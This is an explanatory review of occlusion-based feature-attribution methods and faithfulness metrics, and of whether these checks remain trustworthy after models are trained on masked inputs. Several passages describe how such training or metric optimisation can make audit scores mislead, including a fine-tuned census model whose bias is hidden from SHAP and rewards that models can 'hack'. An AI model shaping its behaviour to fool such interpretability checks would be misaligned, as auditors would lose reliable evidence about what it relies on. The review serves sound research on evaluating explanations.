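# Training on occlusion signals and the reliability of occlusion-based checks afterward

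## Occlusion scores and the checks built on them

An occlusion check tests which parts of an input a machine-learning model relies on. Someone hides part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a word in a sentence, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. A large drop in the model's confidence suggests that the hidden part mattered. The check needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers have used it for more than a decade, first to explain single predictions and later also to grade other explanation methods. More recently, some have used the same measurement as a reward in training. It is an open question whether the check still works on a model trained that way.

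*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a vision-language model's answer to a question about an image depends on that image. The method holds the answer fixed and measures how much the probability the model assigns to it falls when every pixel is set to zero. The paper first uses this estimate for diagnosis. Among 6,400 answers from InternVL2.5-4B, 69.0% of the wrong ones failed to depend on the image, the question or both. The paper then makes the same estimate part of a reward. Training reinforces answers whose probability falls a lot when the image is blanked, provided they also depend on the question and the model is confident enough in them.

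If a model's confidence collapses when an auditor blanks some images, that is fair evidence that the model was using the images, provided it wasn't trained on occlusion signals. If it was, the training may have made the model read images more carefully, or it may have changed how the model responds to blank images and left its use of real ones about the same. The auditor can't distinguish these cases from the drop in confidence alone.

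Other methods train more directly on the model's response to masked images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add a training term that increases the difference between the model's output distributions for the whole image and for a copy with, for example, 60% of its patches masked. They warn that a model may "hack" this term, which has no upper limit, and they add a penalty to keep training from collapsing. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, try a similar masking reward, but the test they propose edits the image instead of masking it. The edit changes the correct answer, and the test counts how often a model gives the same answer to both versions.

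### The score and the replacement rule

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, usually the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Write x∖S for the same input with a set of features S hidden, where a feature may be a pixel, a patch or a word. The occlusion score of S is

occlusion(S) = f(x) − f(x∖S)

A positive score means that hiding S lowered the output. A negative one means that the model grew more confident without it.

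The image version goes back to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether an image classifier finds the object in a photograph or just uses the surroundings, they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, which gives a heat map. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers was the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

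Most models accept only complete inputs, so something has to replace the hidden pixels, but the task doesn't require grey or any other particular filler. The choice of filler is the replacement rule. Zhou and colleagues soon swapped the grey square for random pixels, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records, and others have used black or blur. For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) list several options in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*: deleting the word, replacing it with a special mask token, setting its vector to zero, and averaging the model's predictions over possible substitutes. They also try leaving the text unchanged and switching off the model's attention to the word.

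The rule for filling in a hidden input can determine its occlusion score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, at the point (1, 1). The paper applies the example to other attribution methods, but occlusion scores behave the same way. Replacing either input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input has an occlusion score of 1. If the filler for the first input is 1 instead, hiding that input changes nothing and its score drops to 0, while the second input keeps its score of 1. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases.

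Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, carried the idea over to text. They erased single dimensions of the vectors that stand for words, then whole words, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over examples. A relative change behaves quite differently from a plain difference. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the occlusion score is 0.4 but the relative change is about 5.6, because the log-likelihood started close to zero. This helps to explain how "masterpiece" could reach 104 in one of their networks. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign from their tables, where a positive number means that erasing the word hurt.)

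Two of their findings matter for models trained on masks. First, with GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, a single dimension dominated the scores on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another dimension dominated, and removing both did not reduce accuracy. A high score therefore describes one trained network, and the task itself may not need the feature at all. Second, when they trained networks with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of a network during training, importance spread more evenly across the dimensions. Hiding parts of the network during training had therefore already changed the scores a decade before anyone used a blanked image as a reward the way He and colleagues do.

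### LIME, SHAP and RISE

Occluding one feature at a time misses effects that depend on combinations of features. Three popular methods address this by hiding many features at once. Each produces an attribution, a set of scores for how important each feature is to one prediction.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, which splits an input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words in text or "superpixels" (patches of similar pixels) in images. LIME removes random sets of words, or greys out random sets of superpixels, and runs the model on each masked input. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to masked inputs that are closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. The method has caught real faults. For example, one classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy,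 but LIME traced a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, the Shapley value. Let f(S) be the output when only the features in S are visible, and n the number of features. Feature i then receives

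φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. In words: reveal the features in a random order, note how much the output moves when i appears, and average over all orders. In the multiplication example with 0 as the filler, each input gets ½, and the two shares add up to the output. Because most models cannot take inputs with gaps, Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected output given the visible features. If the features are independent and the model is linear, this comes down to filling each gap with the feature's average value. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice their Kernel SHAP samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the full fit returns Shapley values.

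RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, skips the linear fit. It lays N random masks over an image, records the output each time, and scores a pixel p by

importance(p) ≈ [ 1 / (N · E[M]) ] · Σ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(p)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, Mₖ(p) is 1 if mask k leaves pixel p visible and 0 if it blacks the pixel out, and E[M] is the share of masks that leave a pixel visible. The result is the average output over the masks that show the pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues build the masks by enlarging small random grids, which gives soft-edged blobs. They caution that masking each pixel independently can change the output sharply for reasons unrelated to the content.

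### Faithfulness and its four metrics

These methods often disagree, so researchers needed a standard for judging them. The usual one is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending may be worse off than a judge who sees none. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. Grading its explanation against a box drawn around the car would penalise the explanation for correctly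 including the road.

Nobody can look up the true reasoning process, though, so researchers turned to erasure instead. If an explanation ranks a word first, removing that word should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg call such tests "stress tests" for heat maps and trace them to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that parts of the input contribute independently. The multiplication example violates this assumption. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

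Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two of the standard metrics, deletion and insertion. Let Tₛ be the top s features in the explanation's ranking. In the form that Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, write out, and with every feature counted,

deletion = (1/n) · [ f(x∖T₁) + f(x∖T₂) + … + f(x∖Tₙ) ]

insertion = (1/n) · [ f(T₁) + f(T₂) + … + f(Tₙ) ]

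A good explanation has a low deletion score, because the output drops sharply early on, and a high insertion score, because the output recovers early. Deletion is also called pixel-flipping, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still lists it among the main ways to evaluate explanations.

Insertion and deletion scores also depend on the replacement rule. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, partly because sharp-edged regions on a blank canvas can create false evidence (an oval patch may look like a balloon) and partly because blur "gives higher scores for all methods". For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier fills in small blurred regions from their surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that the rule was chosen partly for its effect on the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence*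 (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts from solid black.

The other two metrics come from DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of text datasets in which people have marked the passages that justify each label. For an explanation that names a set of words E,

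comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖E)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(E)

Comprehensiveness is high when the model's confidence drops after the words an explanation names are removed, and sufficiency is low when its confidence stays about the same with only those words kept. When an explanation ranks words instead of selecting a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

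Sufficiency scores are easy to misread because papers differ on the sign. This report follows *ERASER*, where lower is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign, so higher is better. Hase and colleagues state that lower is better but print their search objective as maximising sufficiency.

### The four metrics on one film review

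An invented classifier rates the review "Slow but utterly wonderful" positive with confidence 0.90. A mask token replaces each removed word, and an explanation ranks the words in the order "wonderful", "utterly", "but", "slow". The table gives invented confidences in "positive" as words are removed or restored in that order.

| Words taken from the top of the ranking | Confidence with these words hidden | Confidence with only these words visible |
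|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| wonderful, utterly | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| wonderful, utterly, but | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| all four | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Deletion is the average of the middle column, 1.20 / 4 = 0.30. Insertion is the average of the last column, 3.60 / 4 = 0.90. If the explanation names only "wonderful", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Adding "utterly" to the explanation lowers sufficiency to −0.05, because the model's confidence is higher on those two words alone than on the whole review, which also contains "slow".

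The 0.40 in the bottom row is an odd value to include in the average. It is the classifier's output on four mask tokens, so none of the review's words contributed to it.

Something similar happens when comprehensiveness and sufficiency go together into one score, as they do in the comparisons of Hsia and colleagues. In the sign used here the combination is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and f(x) cancels:

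comprehensiveness − sufficiency = f(E) − f(x∖E)

For "wonderful", the combined score is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. It no longer includes the model's output on the actual review and depends only on two masked inputs.

### Producing an attribution and grading one

LIME, SHAP, RISE and plain occlusion use masking to produce an attribution, and the four metrics use it to grade one. Because both steps rely on masking, a good grade often isn't independent confirmation of the attribution.

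In the film review, the occlusion score of "wonderful" is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. This is also the comprehensiveness of the one-word explanation "wonderful", because both numbers come from the same two runs of the model. The word with the highest occlusion score therefore always gives the one-word explanation with the highest comprehensiveness, and any reaction to the mask token itself affects both numbers equally. If the word is deleted instead of masked, and the confidence falls only to 0.60, both numbers become 0.30. Since they match under either rule, their agreement cannot show which rule, if either, gives an accurate measure of how much the model relied on "wonderful" when it read the whole review.

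The overlap is only partial with longer explanations and cleverer methods, but it remains. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that a brute-force search for the pixel ordering with the best deletion-style score would yield a valid explanation, closely related to occlusion. Hase and colleagues do something similar for text, searching directly for the words that score best. Their search beat the second-best method by up to 17 points of comprehensiveness.

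The baseline results in *ERASER* fit the same pattern. DeYoung and colleagues compared attributions from LIME, attention weights and gradients, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored 0.437 and gradients scored 0.180. LIME may be the more faithful method, but it would have had an edge in any case because it learns its scores by leaving words out, which is also how comprehensiveness is measured. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

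A check is still informative when it uses the same mask as the explanation it tests. A poor grade counts against the explanation, because the explanation failed to predict the model's response even to that kind of masking. A good grade is somewhat better evidence for a gradient-based method, which never queried a masked input, than for LIME. But a good grade can't show that the mask itself is valid, and training on masked inputs changes how a model responds to the mask.

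There are four main views on what such training means for the checks' reliability. One is that the checks were never reliable on ordinary models, because masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the score reflects both the lost information and the model's unfamiliarity with the input. Hase and colleagues think the remedy is to train on randomly masked inputs with their correct labels, so that a model's response to a mask reflects something it learned from data. Yoshikawa and Iwata train the model to improve the insertion and deletion scores of its explanations, and hold that this makes the explanations more faithful. Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness sharply without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs, and conclude that such metrics stop being useful once someone optimises them.

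## Why ordinary training leaves occlusion scores undetermined

The four views disagree about how masked training affects the checks, but they share the premise that ordinary training uses only whole inputs, whereas an occlusion score also depends on the model's output on a masked input. The training loss penalises wrong answers about real reviews or photographs. It has no term for a review with a mask token in it, so training never directly corrects the model's output on one. Two models can therefore agree on every real input and still have very different occlusion scores.

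### Two models with the same predictions

Suppose two sentiment classifiers agree on every real review, and both give one review 0.90 for "positive". An auditor hides word A in that review, then restores it and hides word B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the whole review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Output with A masked | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Output with B masked | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Occlusion score of A | 0.30 | 0.70 |
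| Occlusion score of B | 0.05 | 0.75 |

By the scores, Model 1 relies mostly on A, while Model 2 relies on both words and slightly more on B. The comprehensiveness of the best one-word explanation rises from 0.30 to 0.75, which would count as a big gain in faithfulness on a benchmark, even though nobody who used the two models on real reviews could tell them apart.

The scores could differ even more than this. Hsia and colleagues point out that if a model's confidence on the whole input is c, comprehensiveness can be anything from c − 1 to c. Here the range is −0.10 to 0.90, and the ordinary training loss is the same across it.

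Hase and colleagues give the example of training BERT, a language model, to rate the sentiment of single words, then explaining its ratings by masking. Once the word is hidden, only the mask token is left, so every occlusion score is f(word) − f(mask token), where f is the model's rating. Training on the sentiment data doesn't determine the model's output for the mask token. Hase and colleagues argue that this output depends largely on the model's built-in tendencies and on the random seed. If one training run gives the mask token 0.5 and another gives it 0.8, a word rated 0.9 in both runs has an occlusion score of 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

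The problem remains even when occlusion avoids unfamiliar tokens. Suppose two numerical features are always equal in the data. The functions x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ then give the same output on every real input. At the point (1, 1), all three output 1. Replacing x₁ with 0 changes their outputs to 0, 1 and −1, so the occlusion scores of x₁ are 1, 0 and 2. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show more generally that if the data has n features but varies in only d directions, any model belongs to an n(n − d)-dimensional family of functions that give the same outputs on the data.

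They also produced a nearly matching pair of networks by training. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with an added penalty on how much the output changes when a record's entry for sex is switched. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Its SHAP score for sex, computed by filling gaps with values from other records and averaged over the data, fell to zero. The penalty is itself a training term on altered inputs, and it targets nearly the same quantity that the check measures.

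Scores can also diverge without any deliberate penalty. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 tabular datasets. When two models gave the same label, their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Tree-based models agreed well with each other and much less with linear models trained on the same data, so the type of model seems to determine much of what the data does not. The result is weaker than the two-model example because models that give the same label may differ in confidence, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in their outputs on whole inputs.

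*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the term "explanatory multiplicity" for contradictory attributions from equally accurate models. Its remedy is to build the definition of an absent feature into the design, so that every training run shares it. The other option is to train on masked inputs, but its effect depends heavily on what the training rewards.

### The target in random-mask training

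Random-mask training, such as Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training, trains the model to predict the correct label from a masked input. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that label. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) work out which output minimises this loss.

Let m be a mask and x_S the features it leaves visible. If the choice of mask is independent of the data, the average loss is a weighted sum over masks:

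average loss = Σₘ P(m) · E[ −log f_Y(x_S, m) ]

where f_Y is the probability given to the correct label Y. Each mask then sets its own prediction problem. Within one of these problems, take all the examples that look the same once masked. The model has to give them the same output, because it can't tell them apart. Let p_y be the share of them with label y, and q_y the probability the model gives to y. Their average loss is

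−Σ p_y log q_y = −Σ p_y log p_y + Σ p_y log(p_y / q_y)

The model has no influence on −Σ p_y log p_y. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the best possible output is

f_y(x_S, m) = p(y | x_S)

which is the probability of the label given the visible features.

In the example, suppose that 70% of the reviews that match this one everywhere except at word A are positive. With A masked, an output of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for Model 1's output of 0.60 and 1.19 for Model 2's output of 0.20. Random-mask training pushes both models' outputs towards 0.70, which would give A a score of 0.20 in each model.

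This result depends on several conditions, including that the masks are independent of the content. If someone hides "wonderful" only in positive reviews, the gap itself is a clue, and the best output becomes p(y | x_S, m), which takes the mask m into account. Covert and colleagues find this fault in INVASE, where the choice of visible features depends on the input. The filler must also be a value that doesn't occur in real data. A model can't distinguish a black mask from part of a black cat unless it receives the mask as an extra input.

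Training also has to cover the masks that the auditor will use. If a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature, nearly all masks of a large input hide about half of it. Covert and colleagues therefore first pick at random how many features to show. Counterfactual Training keeps between 5% and 50% of the words, so the derivation doesn't directly apply to a long review with one word hidden.

Finally, the model needs enough capacity and data to reach the optimum. This is hard with text and images, where almost every masked input is unique and the model has to generalise from similar ones. Frye and colleagues tested a closely related method on a problem small enough to calculate the lowest achievable error. They trained a second network on masked inputs to reproduce the outputs of a model that predicts drug use from ten yes-or-no features. The lowest achievable mean squared error was 0.0436,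 and the network reached 0.0441. Filling in the masked features with other people's answers gave 0.0634. For photographs and reviews, the lowest achievable error is unknown.

The optimum can also be described in terms of the model's outputs on whole inputs. By the law of total probability,

p(y | x_S) = Σ p(hidden values | x_S) · p(y | x_S, hidden values)

where the sum runs over every way of filling the gap. If the model is also optimal on whole inputs, the last factor is its own output on the completed input. Its output on the masked input is then the average of its outputs on the completed versions, weighted by how likely each completion is given what is visible. This is called removing features by their conditional distribution. Suppose that only two words ever complete "Slow but utterly …": "wonderful", 60% of the time, with an output of 0.90, and "dull", 40% of the time, with an output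 of 0.10. The output with the last word masked should then be 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58.

Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given model and data distribution, no other removal rule is consistent with the laws of probability. Filling a region with a constant such as grey is consistent with them only for an imaginary dataset in which those pixels are always grey. Blurring a region doesn't fully remove it, because the result still depends on the original pixels.

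### Contrast training and score-targeted training

Contrast training has no such optimum, because it rewards only a difference between two outputs. In Wang and colleagues' version, the reward is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the whole image and on the masked image. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.90 when it sees the whole image.

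| Probability of the right answer on the masked image | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 |

If the masked image and the question give no clue to the answer, the sensible output is a probability of 0.50. But the reward keeps growing as the probability falls below 0.50, by about 2.1 for every further tenfold cut, without limit. The reward is also the same whether the model becomes nearly certain without the image (0.999) or properly unsure (0.50). Wang and colleagues' extra penalty keeps both outputs concentrated on a few answers, but it doesn't specify which answer is right for a masked image.

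Some of the increase may be genuine, since a model that gets better at interpreting images will be more confident on the unmasked image. But confidence that is already 0.90 can rise by only 0.10, so any rise in the occlusion score beyond that must come from a change in the output on the masked image.

In score-targeted training, the loss includes the explanation itself. Yoshikawa and Iwata run an explanation method such as LIME on the model during training, mask the image according to the resulting ranking, and adjust the model to improve its insertion and deletion scores. With Tₛ as before, the two terms they add to the loss are

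insertion term = average over s of [ −log f(Tₛ) ]

deletion term = average over s of [ log f(x∖Tₛ) − log f(x) ]

(In practice they smooth the masks to compute gradients.) Training can lower these terms by changing the model's outputs on masked images or by changing the ranking so that different pixels are masked.

The insertion term is the same cross-entropy loss as in random-mask training, except that the masks come from an explanation. During training, the explanation is for the correct label, so the masks depend on the label and the independence condition fails. The shape of the visible region could then reveal the label. The deletion term has no lower limit and keeps falling as f(x∖Tₛ) approaches zero, even if the remaining pixels are good evidence for the label. These are weaknesses in the objective, and only experiments can establish how far trained models exploit them.

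### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Random-mask training does give the output on a masked input a definite meaning. But if a model reaches the optimum, the occlusion score of the hidden features is

p(y | x) − p(y | x_S)

and nothing in this formula refers to the model. Every model that reaches the optimum has the same scores, because the scores describe how labels and features go together in the data. Researchers who work on Shapley values have long argued over whether scores like this explain a model at all.

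Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against conditional removal, which fills in hidden features based on the visible ones. They take two binary features that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 half of the time, and a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ that ignores x₂. At the point (1, 1), conditional removal gives both features a Shapley value of ¼, because x₂ gets credit for what it reveals about x₁. Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal or interventional removal, which fills each gap from the feature's usual distribution, regardless of what is visible. This gives x₁ a value of ½ and x₂ a value of 0. They give a causal argument for this choice. The inputs of a program cause its output, so to find the effect of one input, you set it yourself and leave the others as they would normally be.

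For plain occlusion, conditional removal causes the opposite error. Hiding x₁ leaves the output at 1 because x₁ can be inferred from x₂, so the only feature the model uses scores 0. Random-mask training has a similar result. If the label always equals both features, a model that reaches the optimum predicts the label from whichever feature is visible, and each feature scores 0 when hidden alone. These scores would be the same whether the model uses x₁, x₂ or a mixture when both are visible.

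Marginal removal has its own weakness, the indeterminacy described at the start of this section. It tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. That is harmless when the model is a known formula, but a trained network could output almost anything there. Frye and colleagues measured the effect on an outlier detector with 20 features, in which outliers differed from normal points only in the first five. Although the detector was 100% accurate, under marginal removal those five features did not get the five highest scores in a quarter of cases when the noise was low, and in two-thirds when it was high. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. However, Frye and colleagues judged errors by how they had generated the data, and the detector may not have used the features in quite that way.

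Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose. For someone refused a loan, the bank's model is what matters. They trained a model on loan records and changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal scores. This is expected because their model was linear, and in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting it to its average. For a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug, the model is only a tool for finding them. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the conditional ranking found more of them. Chen and colleagues still consider truth to the model the better goal for most explanations.

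Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal but concede that it can make unused features look important, and that marginal removal may suit people who want to know how a model computes its predictions. The field still hasn't settled on one approach. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal approach "has proven dominant" in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional approach as standard. Sarpong and Commey treat the two approaches as answers to different questions. Marginal removal estimates how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a different value, and conditional removal estimates how much we learn about the prediction by observing the feature.

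In the census experiment, a score of zero for sex is correct by Janzing and colleagues' standard if the fine-tuned network no longer responds to that entry. Frye and colleagues see the zero as concealment, because the network makes almost the same decisions as before and so has the same bias. Their conditional Shapley values were similar for the original and fine-tuned networks. Plain occlusion might well miss the bias even with conditional removal, because hiding the entry for sex changes little if the other entries in a record reveal the person's sex.

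## The view that masking checks are unreliable before any special training

If ordinary models react to a mask mostly because their training data contained no masked inputs, then occlusion scores were already a poor guide to what models rely on before anyone trained on the scores, and such training can't make them much less reliable.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and it classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered images still contained much of the information needed to classify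 them.

Retraining recovered about 63 points of the 76-point fall, which leaves about 13 points attributable to the missing pixels. Much of the 63 points probably came from the first network's unfamiliarity with mostly blank images. It is hard to say how much, because the new network may have learned to use pixels that the first one ignored. In that case, some of the 63 points also came from removing pixels that the first network relied on.

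### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to let a model get used to the filler before measuring anything. Their procedure, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), grades an attribution method in four steps:

1. Run the method on a trained model for every image in the training and test sets, and rank each image's pixels.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels, such as 90%, with the average colour.
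3. Train a new model from random initial weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better grade, because the pixels that the method ranked highest held more of the useful information.

They applied this to 18 attribution methods on three datasets, at five removal levels and with five training runs each. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. These are some of the ImageNet results:

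| Ranking | Accuracy (%) with the top 90% removed | Accuracy (%) with only the top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop changes how the gradient passes back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image.

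Under ROAR, removing the pixels ranked highest by the first three methods reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, although these methods had appeared to work without retraining. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the methods are no better than guessing, and that the ordinary deletion test had hidden this. The last column shows a different pattern. Keeping the top 10% of pixels under Integrated Gradients gave higher accuracy than keeping a random 10%, while SmoothGrad-Squared, which was far ahead on the removal test, did no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues give the keeping test less weight because it separates the methods poorly, but the two tests still differ on which methods beat a random ranking.

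### The costs of retraining

ROAR evaluates an explanation of one model by the accuracy of another. Hooker and colleagues defend this by arguing that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. In Janzing and colleagues' example, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model uses only x₁, an attribution that correctly identifies x₁ gets the worst possible score because the new model learns from x₂ instead.

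Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing many removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone. This test can reveal redundancy in the data, but not which copy the original model used. Like conditional removal, retraining measures what the data can support, which may differ from what a particular model does.

Another difficulty in the table is that both ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking were more useful than a random selection of pixels. Removing the top 90% left only the bottom-ranked 10%, which still gave 68.20% accuracy. The top-ranked 10% gave 70.38%.

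Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. Attribution scores can be negative, so the lowest-ranked pixels are those that count against the predicted class, and these are often very informative. Suppose a classifier treats stripes, which both zebras and tigers have, mainly as a sign of a zebra. In a zebra photograph the stripes rank near the top, so ROAR removes them. In a tiger photograph they have a negative score for "tiger", so they stay. Only tigers have stripes in the altered dataset, and a new network can recognise tigers by their stripes alone. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR rates the attribution method poorly even though its ranking was correct.

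Pixels that support the correct class can even receive negative scores. A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a feature that slightly raises the raw score for "tiger" but raises the scores for other classes much more will lower the probability of "tiger".

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. One ranks pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, and the other keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. In their example, with 90% of the pixels gone, keeping the top-ranked pixels gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR, while removing pixels by score size gave accuracy 6% below random removal, as expected if the method finds relevant pixels. They also propose a test that retrains only the last layer of the original model. Because the rest of the network stays unchanged, this partly answers the complaint about evaluating a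 different model. The test runs about 100 times faster than full retraining on the kept pixels.

Cai and colleagues have weaker evidence for their corrections than for their diagnosis. On three small image datasets, Integrated Gradients came first under the keeping tests, which they count in the tests' favour because it should come first in theory. But Integrated Gradients measures each pixel's contribution relative to the same filler that the tests use, which may give it an advantage. On a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image model, the method's results were almost indistinguishable from random. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in Integrated Gradients. They may be right, but the results can't do much to validate the tests if a bad result counts only against the method.

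### Class information in the shape of the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem that keeping pixels instead of removing them doesn't solve. In a task where the model has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good attribution method highlights the object, and ROAR greys it out. The new network can still get every answer right from the position of the grey patch, so the good method fails the test.

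Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, and let I(A; B) be the information that A and B share. Rong and colleagues split the information that x′ gives about the class as follows:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Retrained accuracy depends on the left side, I(x′; C). The test is meant to measure only I(x′; C | M), the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known. I(M; C) is the information about the class in the mask's shape alone. The subtracted term, I(M; C | x′), is what the mask adds once the masked image is known. With a constant filler this term is close to zero, because the masked image already shows where the mask is, so it offsets almost none of the class information that the mask's shape leaks.

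The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier only on the masks of images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, without any pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a filler that is hard to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method fills them all in together by solving one system of linear equations.

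To test the new filler, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A good method should do well on both tests. With a constant filler and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, essentially zero. With the new filler, it was 0.61.

The new filler also made retraining nearly unnecessary. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining and test the original model directly. Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), takes under 1% of ROAR's computing time.

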